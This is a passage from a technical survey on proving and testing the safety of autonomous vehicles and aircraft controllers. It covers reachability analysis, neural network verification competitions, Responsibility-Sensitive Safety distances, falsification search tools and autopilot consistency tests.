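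$$V(x) = \min_{\delta}\,\max_{u}\; h(x, u, \delta(u)).$$

Here $\delta$ is the disturbance player's rule for responding to the controller. In *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025), the disturbance player commits to this rule before the controller chooses its inputs. The rule can still respond to each input as soon as the controller applies it, which *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (2024) describes as an "instantaneous informational advantage" for the disturbance. The rule only has to be *non-anticipative*, which means that its response at any moment may depend on the controller's past and current inputs but not on its future ones.

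A game with one move each shows why the order matters. Suppose a car and a cyclist meet on a narrow road, each moves left or right, and they collide if they choose the same side. Let the margin be 1 metre if they choose different sides and −1 metre if they choose the same one. If the cyclist moves first and the car responds, the car can always secure 1 metre. If the car moves first and the cyclist responds in the worst possible way, the car can secure only −1 metre:

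$$\min_d \max_u h(u,d) = 1, \qquad \max_u \min_d h(u,d) = -1.$$

In any game, the number on the right is at most the number on the left. A bound computed with the disturbance moving last therefore also holds against opponents with less information, such as a fixed script or random traffic, whereas one computed with the car moving last holds only if other road users reveal their moves in advance. The order makes no difference in some cases, for example when two cars brake in a straight line. Each car's braking adds a separate term to the equation for the gap, so neither gains by seeing the other's current input first.

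Analysts compute $V$ by working backwards in time from the failure states, using the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that the sign of $V$ at a given state shows whether the controller can meet the requirement from there. If $V$ is positive, the controller can meet the requirement whatever the disturbance does within its limits.

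This result describes the best possible controller, which may be very different from the software in a particular car. *RAnGE* (2024) shows that the best controller and the worst disturbance follow directly from the value function, so an engineer could install that controller. To certify an existing controller, the engineer fixes its responses and minimises over the disturbance alone. As with testing on a grid, both calculations grow rapidly with the number of coordinates. Describing the positions and velocities of two aircraft in two dimensions takes eight coordinates, and 100 values for each give $10^{16}$ states.

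### Bounding a neural network

Nobody can read a neural network controller's worst response directly from its thousands or millions of parameters, so verification tools take a region of possible inputs and try to prove that no input in it leads to a forbidden output.

Suppose a tiny network receives a number $x$ between −1 and 1. One unit outputs $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Another unit does the same with $-x$, and the network adds the two results. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove a requirement that the sum stay below 1.5. But if a verification tool splits the region at $x = 0$, one of the units is always zero in each half, so the sum is at most 1 in both. These two short calculations prove the requirement for every input between −1 and 1. The leading tools work similarly, but they use bounds that depend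 linearly on the inputs, which are tighter than plain intervals. They keep splitting until they prove the requirement, find a counterexample or run out of time.

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports that there is no conflict. Its decision tables take up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a design that replaces the tables with 45 neural networks totalling about three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft (the "intruder"), and the speeds of both aircraft.

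Researchers wrote ten requirements for these networks. One is that the system must order a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the requirements apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved the requirement in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

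The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
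| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Proof methods now work on much larger networks than they did when Corso and colleagues described their limits in 2020, but a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are hard to bound even when they are tiny. No tool proved any requirement for the traffic-sign networks.

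In most of the image problems, the task is to determine whether a picture keeps its label when every pixel may change slightly. A proof of this kind does not cover a sign half hidden by snow unless somebody first describes all such pictures as a region of inputs.

The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Anyone can check a supposed counterexample by running it, but a false claim of proof may go unnoticed. A tool called ACT, which made ten errors on other problems, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so the competition could not show whether the extra proofs were correct. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that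 can be checked independently.

### From single decisions to collisions

Requirements for a single network output relate only indirectly to safety. *DeepSafe* (2017) found small input changes that altered the advice of one ACAS Xu network. Experts on the system agreed that the examples were valid but did not consider them crucial. Conversely, a network may give reasonable advice at each moment and still steer the aircraft into a collision over a minute or two. A proof has to include the motion of both aircraft to rule that out.

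Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a proof that covered every case in their model. They started from all states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other and worked backwards one second at a time. If they could trace any of these states back to an encounter that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, the system was unsafe. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They assumed perfect sensors, turns that followed the advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, which made the task easy for the system.

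The proof failed within a minute. The search found collisions, which also occurred with the original, unrounded networks. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back and caused a collision.

Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. For this range they proved the rounded system safe, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, slightly below the range, the original networks still allowed a collision. Even within the range, the proof covers only the rounded system, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding step too. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass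 through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 for aircraft whose vertical separation was changing. At the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average, and in all of them the system's own aircraft flew slower than 453 feet per second. With changing separation, about seven collisions occurred in 150 million runs, all with that aircraft flying slower than 344 feet per second. The backward search found collisions at 882 and 964 feet per second, so someone with only the simulation results might have wrongly concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

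### The smallest sensor error that causes a failure

Real sensors are imperfect, so it is useful to know how much sensor error a controller can handle. For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, one method can calculate this limit to within a small numerical tolerance.

From a given starting state, the method builds a tree of possible futures with a branch for each action. The action the network would choose from correct readings needs no sensor error. For every other action, a verification tool finds the smallest error in the readings that would make the network choose it. The method scores each branch by the largest error on it and always extends the branch with the lowest score. By the time it reaches a failure, it has explored every future that needs less error and found them all safe. If it stops early, the error level it has reached is still a certified lower bound on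 the error needed to cause a failure. It can also start from a collision and work backwards.

The method's developers tried it on ACAS Xu and three other simulated systems, in which an aircraft joins a leader in formation (Dubins Rejoin), a cart balances a pole (Cart Pole) and a spacecraft lands on the moon (Lunar Lander). The networks for those three are small, with 129 to 512 neurons, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), which used them as test problems.

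For ACAS Xu, errors of 0.63% of each reading's range were enough to cause the most easily forced collision. An error of about 5 degrees in the intruder's direction was enough even with all other readings correct. Dubins Rejoin tolerated errors of up to 7.1%. Cart Pole tolerated errors of up to 1.6%, but over only 15 time steps. Lunar Lander crashed from many starting states without any sensor error, and from others only with sensor error.

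Each of these least-error failures required more than one bad reading. For ACAS Xu and Dubins Rejoin, most required errors in more than three-quarters of the time steps. Such failures are therefore more likely to come from a sensor with a lasting bias, or from an attacker who feeds it false positions, than from an occasional small glitch.

Comparing the method with ordinary attacks on Cart Pole shows how far an observed minimum can be from the true one. In 50 trials where an error of 1.6% was enough for an attack to succeed, two attacks that used simpler rules first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who relied on them would have overestimated the controller's tolerance at least eightfold. A network trained to attack the controller first succeeded at 1.65%.

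The guarantee covers one starting state or one collision state at a time. The developers searched for the most vulnerable state with Bayesian optimisation, the method used in the Segway experiment, which is not guaranteed to find it. On ACAS Xu, the search returned a state that required errors of 0.65% and missed the one that required 0.63%, because the required error jumps between neighbouring states. The figures for whole systems are therefore the smallest errors found, although the figure for each state tested was calculated exactly.

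### A safe distance between two cars

The model of two cars in one lane is simple enough to solve by hand. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) did so in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

They call a following distance safe if the rear car avoids a collision under these conditions: the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$; the rear car accelerates at no more than $a$ during its response time $\rho$; and it then brakes at $b_r$ or more until it stops. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the smallest safe distance is

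$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

The first three terms inside the brackets add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared in the meantime and then brakes at 6. If the front car brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is

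$$15 + 0.25 + 80.08 - 56.25 \approx 39.1 \text{ metres}.$$

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the last term falls to 45 metres and the safe distance rises to 50.3 metres, even though the automated car has not changed.

The formula covers one braking manoeuvre, and an inductive argument extends it to a whole journey. If the distance is safe now, it must become unsafe before a collision can happen. From that moment the rear car follows the prescribed response, and by the definition of the safe distance it cannot hit the front car before it has either stopped or regained a safe distance. If it has stopped, it must not start again until the distance is safe. The same argument then applies each time the distance becomes safe again, so the rear car never hits the front car.

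Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the proof does not hold if the front car brakes harder than assumed. In the worked example, if the automated car follows at 39.1 metres and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the automated car hits it at about 42 km/h in the worst case the rules permit. The proof also assumes that the front car does not reverse. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds a "no comet" assumption to limit the scenario's scope.

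The most pessimistic assumption about the front car is that it can stop instantly. The safe distance would then be 95.3 metres, more than three seconds of travel, and other drivers would constantly move into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set reasonable values, much as the EU's approval rules do in their formula for cut-ins.

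RSS extends the same reasoning to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. It guarantees that the automated car will not cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent them all from hitting it. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. But the proof does not protect passengers from a driver who breaks the rules, though it may help to settle who was at fault.

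### What connects the proof to the machine

All these proofs concern a model, while the actual machine has worn brakes, dirty sensors and software faults, and drives on real roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate "nominal" safety, which means the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work correctly, from "functional" safety, which concerns faults in them. The RSS proof covers only nominal safety. A network running on a computer also differs slightly from the network in a proof, because computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that this rounding can change whether a counterexample very close to the limit counts as a violation.

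One reply is to check the proof's conditions while the machine is running. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) treats RSS as a "control envelope". While the distance is safe, the car may accelerate or brake freely, and otherwise it must carry out the prescribed response. If a monitor enforces this, nobody has to prove anything about the complicated software that normally drives the car. However, the intervention may be harsh and uncomfortable, and the monitor depends on accurate measurements. In the worked example, overestimating the front car's speed by one metre per second makes the calculated safe distance 3.8 metres too short. The monitor also cannot measure how hard the front car can brake.

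Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to limit sensing errors by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one fatality in a billion hours, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two subsystems each fail independently in one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The argument depends heavily on the failures being independent, and a downpour could easily blind a camera and a laser scanner together.

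Another way to deal with differences between the model and reality is to make the model more pessimistic, by allowing harder braking, larger sensor errors or slower responses than anyone expects. The proof then covers any real behaviour within those limits. As the RSS example shows, this pessimism takes up more road space, and it also requires more computation. Bak and Tran describe an earlier method that can allow for sensor uncertainty, inexact turns and pilot delay, but it needed 227 processor-hours to analyse a simplified collision-avoidance system at a single pair of speeds.

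A pessimistic model is only appropriate for proving safety. To demonstrate a fault, it is better to make the model as favourable to the system as possible, as Bak and Tran did. Their model has straight-flying intruders and perfect sensors. A real system must handle these conditions, so a collision under them shows a fault. A proof of safety under the same conditions would not cover an intruder that turns.

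Engineers can also measure how much the model differs from the real system and include that error in the proof. For the taxiing problems in the 2026 competition, for example, the designers had replaced a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway with simple linear formulas, each with an allowance for error. In 59 of 60 regions, the tools proved that the network's output always stayed within the allowance. They found a violation in the other region, where the allowance was too small.

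That calculation can cover every case because it compares two pieces of mathematics, but comparing a model with the physical world requires measurements. The taxiing network includes a program that generates artificial camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, and the 59 proofs hold for those images. Extending the proofs to a real camera would require comparing generated and real images at a finite number of positions. Akella and colleagues made a similar comparison between their simulator and the real Segway, and could then claim only a 95% probability that the Segway would stay upright.

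## Searching for failures in simulation

Most driving software is too complicated for a proof that covers every case, but it can run in a simulator, where crashes are harmless and a search program can use the result of each scenario to choose the next one. The program needs a numerical margin to do this, and real requirements are often harder to turn into a number than "stay one metre clear" because they contain terms like "always", "within ten seconds" and "if".

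### From a rule to a number

*Signal temporal logic* is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines simple inequalities, such as "speed at most 120", using "and", "or", "not", and time-limited versions of "always" and "eventually". Each of these has a rule for computing the margin. For an inequality, the margin is the distance from the limit. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest margin during the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

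Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain this with a simulated car that has an automatic gearbox. The car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, which gives the margin

$$h = 120 - \max_{0 \le t \le 20} \text{speed}(t).$$

The tester sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, and the simulator fills in the values between them, so a scenario is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the period, and the margin is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, so the margin is −0.2 and the car violates the requirement.

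Requirements containing "if" also cause trouble. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first four. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the margin is the larger of two numbers. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car reaches 40. The "not A" part has a margin of 400 and the speed part has a margin of −5, so the overall margin is 400. The car exceeded 35, but the speed limit did not apply because the engine exceeded 3,000. Changing only the speed slightly does not change the overall margin, because the engine's margin is still the larger one. Requirements about gears are difficult for a different reason. Gears are whole numbers, so the margin often stays the same over wide areas and gives the search no direction.

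### Choosing the next scenario

The simplest search starts from a random scenario, changes it a little and keeps the change if the margin falls. This search can get stuck where every small change increases the margin, so simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that increases the margin, but less often as the search goes on. Another option is Bayesian optimisation, which the Segway experiment used.

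When one simulation takes hours, searching a faster approximate model first can save time. The tool ARIsTEO runs the full simulation once, fits a simple model to the result and searches that model for a failure. It then tests the suspected failure in the full simulation. If the system passes, the tool uses the result to improve the model and searches again. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a similar search that uses neural networks and decision trees and also has to rule out failures that occur only in the model.

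Tree search treats a test as a series of choices, each with several branches. Monte Carlo tree search favours branches that have led to low margins before, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it completes the test and records the result on every branch it used. The tool ForeSee uses this search to choose which part of the requirement's formula to target. An ordinary optimiser then lowers the margin of that part alone, so engine speeds in the thousands no longer mask a change in road speed.

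A yearly competition compares such tools on the same simulated systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, with eight tools and random testing as a baseline. Each tool made ten attempts to violate each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table covers the version of the contest that fixes the form of the input signals. It gives the average number of simulations before the first failure, counting only successful attempts.

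| Requirement for the simulated car | Random testing | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | no failure found | 30.7 | 1 | 1,131.7 (5 of 10 attempts) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 18.8 | 20.7 | 1 | 13.7 |
| Third gear, once engaged, holds for 2.5 seconds | 1.5 | 13 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
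| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 472.2 | 53.3 | 316.7 (9 of 10) | 782.2 (6 of 10) |

Other methods can hardly improve on random testing when failures are common, as with the requirement on third gear. Random testing found no way to break the speed limit in ten attempts, because that takes nearly full throttle at several moments in a row. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures understate its performance, since it had to split its 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements for the car. CRLFal trains a neural network to choose the next input based on the run so far, and rewards it at each step for bringing the violation closer. Although limited to 100 simulations per attempt, CRLFal broke all ten requirements for the car every time. Khandait and colleagues nevertheless decline to name a winner, because the tools do not all support the same problems and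 some need tuning for each problem.

GLLMPro prompts a language model for promising inputs, and its first one broke the speed limit. This isn't surprising, since pressing the accelerator is an obvious thing to try. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. When a small language model was given only numbered inputs and margins, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed to break it in one attempt out of ten. When the prompt also named the throttle, the brake and the requirement, the same model needed 1.4 simulations on average and succeeded every time. The theorem that no order of testing beats another applies to a tester who knows nothing about the system, and here a few labels gave the model enough knowledge that the theorem no longer applied.

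With a larger model, their tool matched or beat the best tool of the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements, although it stopped after 100 simulations. It did badly where the names gave no clue. For a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, it found a failure in only one of ten attempts, after 97 simulations, while random testing found one in all ten, after 39 on average. Each proposal for the car took about 82 seconds, so the method saves time only when the simulations are slow.

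### The likeliest path to failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable scenario that ends in failure, because the scenario with the lowest margin may never happen. An engineer learns little, for example, from a simulated collision between two aircraft in which both pilots ignore every instruction and every sensor fails at once.

Its best-known early use was on ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems to which ACAS Xu belongs. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the problem. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator contains models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, all driven by random numbers. At each step a learning agent chooses the seed for the random-number generators, which indirectly determines how the pilots react and how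 noisy the sensors are. The agent doesn't need access to the collision-avoidance system's code.

The agent's reward for each step is the logarithm of that step's probability, and a run that ends without a near-collision incurs a prohibitive penalty. Adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so a higher total means a more likely path. For example, a path to a collision with ten steps that each have a probability of one half totals −6.9. Another path, with nine certain steps and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, totals −9.2. The agent gets a higher reward for the first path, which is about ten times as likely, even though nothing in it looks unusual.

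*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers tested ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The researchers were part of the validation team and received several prototypes. They searched for failures in encounters involving two or three aircraft and compared the prototypes with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was to replace. Any collision-avoidance system will fail in some encounters, so an authority deciding whether to replace one system with another needs to know about failures that the old one would have avoided. The results went to the development team.

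*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) later compared the method more directly with random simulation, using software that predicts an airliner's path. It reports that a version using tree search found more failures, and that these were more severe and more likely. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, notes that researchers have since applied the method to automated driving and language models. It adds that stress testing gives no guarantees, because it may not cover every scenario.

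A well-trained agent may fail so rarely that a search finds no failures to guide it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), which tested agents controlling a simulated humanoid and a simulated racing car. They used the failures of less robust versions of each agent to learn which situations were dangerous, then tested the finished agent in those situations. This found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours, while random testing took days. The method relies on the finished agent having the same kinds of weakness as the less robust versions.

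### Opponents that respond to the system

A tester can also control another vehicle and change its course during the run. The tester can train this opponent by reinforcement learning, as Weng and colleagues did with the car that learned to cause rear-end collisions. Such opponents produce many crashes, including some for which the tested car could not be blamed. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, these made up between 5.9% and 36.7% of the total.

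Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems based on Control Barrier Functions*, calculate the opponent's moves instead of training it. Their example is a small wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The tester doesn't know the robot's controller, but has recordings of 20 successful runs and a rough model of how the robot moves. From the recordings, a program estimates two functions of the robot's position $x$:

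$$h_{\text{goal}} = 0.02 - \lVert x - g \rVert, \qquad h_{\text{obs}} = \lVert x - d \rVert - 0.175.$$

Here $g$ is the goal and $d$ is the obstacle's position. The first function becomes positive when the robot reaches the goal, and the second becomes negative when it gets too close to the obstacle. The tester then solves a game for the obstacle's position:

$$d^{*}(x) = \arg\min_{d}\; \max_{u \in U(x,d)} \; \dot{h}_{\text{goal}}(x,u).$$

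The set $U(x,d)$ contains the moves that do not bring the robot towards the obstacle too fast, and $\dot{h}_{\text{goal}}$ is the robot's rate of progress towards the goal. The tester assumes that the robot will choose the move in this set that makes the most progress, and places the obstacle to make that progress as small as possible. The tester solves the game again as the robot moves, so the obstacle keeps getting in the robot's way.

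In 20 simulated tests with a moving obstacle, the robot always took longer to reach its goal than in the recordings, and in seven tests it crashed. The recordings contain no crashes because only crash-free runs were included. The paper does not compare the method with random obstacle movements, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the game. If some position leaves the robot without any acceptable move, the formula always selects it. Some crashes may therefore have been unavoidable, depending on how the two robots could move.

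The theorem behind the method requires exact versions of both functions. Akella and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds once a program estimates them from recordings. Even with exact functions, a robot that always responds optimally may only come arbitrarily close to the obstacle without touching it. The tests are still useful for finding failures, but passing them does not establish a certified lower bound. A follow-up paper, *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2023), restricts the tester to conditions that a test team can model and produce, such as a range of wind speeds for a drone.

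### Fifteen faults in a driving program

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) read the driving software's code before searching for failures, whereas such searches often treat the software as a black box. They tested the planning part of Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system. This part sorts traffic situations into 14 types, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. The code allows 80 transitions between these types (counting staying in the same one), and the simulator could reproduce 30. The researchers combined those 30 with 32 ways one nearby vehicle might interfere, which gave 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed, keeping the most promising variants for the next round.

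The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, many with the same cause. Kim and colleagues sorted them by hand and identified 15 faults, 14 of them previously unknown. In at least 407 of the 520, the car got stuck, failed to reach its destination or did not carry out an emergency stop, rather than colliding with something.

One fault occurs at stop signs. Apollo stops the car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, which only the stop-sign routine can remove. If the program recalculates its route just after the front of the car has crossed the line, it classifies the car as following a lane, so the wall stays in place and the car remains stopped. In another case, Apollo detected a stationary vehicle about 20 metres ahead and needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, but the part of the program that smooths the ride prevented full braking, and the car hit the vehicle. As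 with Autoware's roundabout fault, neither situation is physically demanding.

To find out what the search contributed, the researchers ran four versions for nine hours each. The full method found ten distinct faults, and random testing found four, the last of them within three hours. Removing either the genetic algorithm or the scenarios based on the code reduced the number to seven. Counting distinct faults is fairer than counting crashes, because many crashes can be repeats of the same case. Li and colleagues mention another test generator that produced 52 accidents but only four different cases.

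However, SafePlanner guides its search with averages rather than a margin. Its score combines the average distance to the other vehicle with the average deviation from the lane's centre and direction. A car that keeps well away for most of the run and crashes at the end can have an average that looks safe, so the search may discard scenarios that are close to a collision.

### When a harder test does not cover an easier one

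Much of this effort would be unnecessary if every autopilot that passed the hardest case also passed the easier ones, but that was not true of five of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested. Those five lack *monotonicity*, which means that performance never improves as the situation gets harder. Li and colleagues call an autopilot with this property "rational".

They derive the hardest merging case from two conditions. Let the car be at distance $x$ from the merge point with speed $v$, and let $T(x,v)$ be the time it needs to get there. The oncoming vehicle approaches at the speed limit $v_{\text{lim}}$ from a distance $x_a$, and the stationary vehicle stands at distance $x_f$ beyond the merge. The car can safely go first if

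$$T(x,v) \le \frac{x_a}{v_{\text{lim}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad B(v') \le x_f,$$

where $v'$ is its speed at the merge point and $B(v')$ is the distance it then needs to stop. The hardest case is the one where both sides are equal.

They ran cases on both sides of this limit for merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. Four of the eight autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) consist of separate modules. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are neural networks that go more or less directly from sensor data to driving.

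The most common failure was going when there was slightly too little room. Every autopilot did this in at least one type of situation, and Transfuser did it in 71.5% of the test cases at junctions with yield signs. Tests near the limit are therefore very good at exposing failures but less useful for ruling them out, because some autopilots also failed in easier cases. All four neural-network autopilots did so, but only one of the modular ones, Apollo, did.

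Changes that should make no difference also affected the result. LMDrive safely merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second vehicle ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but it shows that the decision depended on the second vehicle, which did not affect the gap LMDrive had used before.

Testers also tend to assume that a successful run covers every state along the way. On this assumption, a car that brakes safely from 30 metres per second needs no separate test from 27.5, because it passes through that speed as it slows. The assumption holds for a car that always brakes at a constant rate. At 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. It slows to 27.5 after 12 metres and stops in another 63, the same distance it would need if the test started at 27.5.

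Seven of the eight autopilots lacked this property, which Li and colleagues call determinacy. When Apollo began a test at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than when it passed through that speed after starting at 30. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 metres. None of the eight was determinate when accelerating. The Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely while following an existing plan that took it through a certain position and speed. When the testers started a new run from the same position and speed, with the other vehicle where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated less and crashed.

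A likely explanation is that the software's behaviour also depends on its internal state, such as the plan it is already following. If so, two runs that look identical from outside can be different scenarios.

Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible unless developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate. For braking and accelerating, they recommend one fixed rule that computes the next state from the current one, as constant-rate braking does. With such a design, a few tests near the limit could cover a large and measurable part of the set. They consider this feasible, at least in theory, for conventional designs, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end neural network.

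The evidence comes from open autopilots in four simple kinds of situation, so it is of little use for estimating how common such failures are in commercial robotaxis. Some of the irrational failures might also be due to chance if an autopilot's behaviour varies between runs. But the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to skip the easier tests. Until a maker shows that its system is monotonic, a tester can at least check for consistency by taking a case the system has passed and seeing whether it still passes with more room, a rotated map or an added irrelevant vehicle. The tester does not need to know exactly where the limit lies to run these checks.

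### Checking the results of a search

A reported failure may come from the tools rather than the system being tested, so the competition's organisers rerun the submitted inputs with an independent checker. The checker did not confirm some failures found by a tool called FalCAuN, which samples the signals only at separate moments and can miss what happens in between. In another case, the checker rejected inputs because the throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees and the rules required it to be lower. The original values had been slightly below the limit, but the file format had rounded them up.

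It is harder to tell whether the simulator caused a failure. One of the faults SafePlanner found left Apollo unable to change lanes. Apollo allows a lane change only if the distance between the lanes' centres is at most half their combined width plus 0.3 metres. Its map gave each lane a width of 3.5 metres, so the limit was 3.8 metres, but the measured distance was 3.88 metres. A map that matched the road better might have avoided the problem, but Apollo's failure to warn anyone that it could not change lanes would still be a fault.

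Simulated traffic is another weak point. Popular simulators typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded journeys, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). A replayed car will not brake when another car pulls out in front of it, so it can cause a crash that a human driver would have prevented. It can also hide a crash that would have happened if a driver had reacted and the tested car had misjudged the reaction. Replaying a failure in a second simulator or on a track can expose a false alarm, but it cannot recover failures that the first simulator was unable to produce.

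A system may still be able to fail when no tool finds a failure, as the steam condenser in the 2026 competition shows. A neural network controls the condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run. No tool that tried to break this requirement succeeded in its ten attempts. But FReaK, a tool that did not take part in 2026, had broken it in all ten attempts the year before, after 45 simulations on average. In the freer version of the contest, teams choose how to describe the input signals, so FReaK may have searched inputs that the others left out.

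One remedy is to estimate how much of the input space could still contain failures. Part-X, a method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, divides the space into regions and calculates an upper limit, at 95% confidence, for the share that fails. The published limits are not reliable enough for this purpose. For the requirement that second gear hold for 2.5 seconds, with the fixed form of input, the limit is zero. But Part-X found failures in all ten attempts, and random testing needed only 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests that more than 1% of the inputs fail. Running several search methods, including random testing, is a more dependable check, though it provides no upper limit.

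Kim and colleagues repaired four of the 15 faults in Apollo, reran the scenarios and found that the problems had gone, with no apparent side effects. They did not try to repair the faults in path optimisation, because changing that part could break scenarios that already worked. Developers can keep old failures as a permanent set of tests to check whether a known fault has returned. They also need to search again after each substantial change to the software, because a new weakness may lie somewhere else, as it did for the two controllers of the walking robot Cassie.

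## Which collisions count as failures

A search program that may do anything to a car will always find a crash. Suppose the automated car from the cut-in example is travelling at 20 metres per second with a perfect driver that reacts instantly and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, about the most that ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. If the closing speed is 10 metres per second, the gap still shrinks by 5 metres before the car matches the other car's speed. If the other car cuts in 4 metres ahead, the two collide unless there is room to swerve, and the tester can fill that room with a third car. The tester can also have another car drive into a parked one.

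If the tester has no limits, the true minimum is therefore negative for every vehicle, so it cannot separate good software from bad. In the talk *Testing “it” in an open world assumption*, Toyota researcher Fainekos (2023) concludes that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement. A useful requirement has the form "never crash, unless", and the hard part is deciding which exceptions to allow.

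### Four limits on the tester

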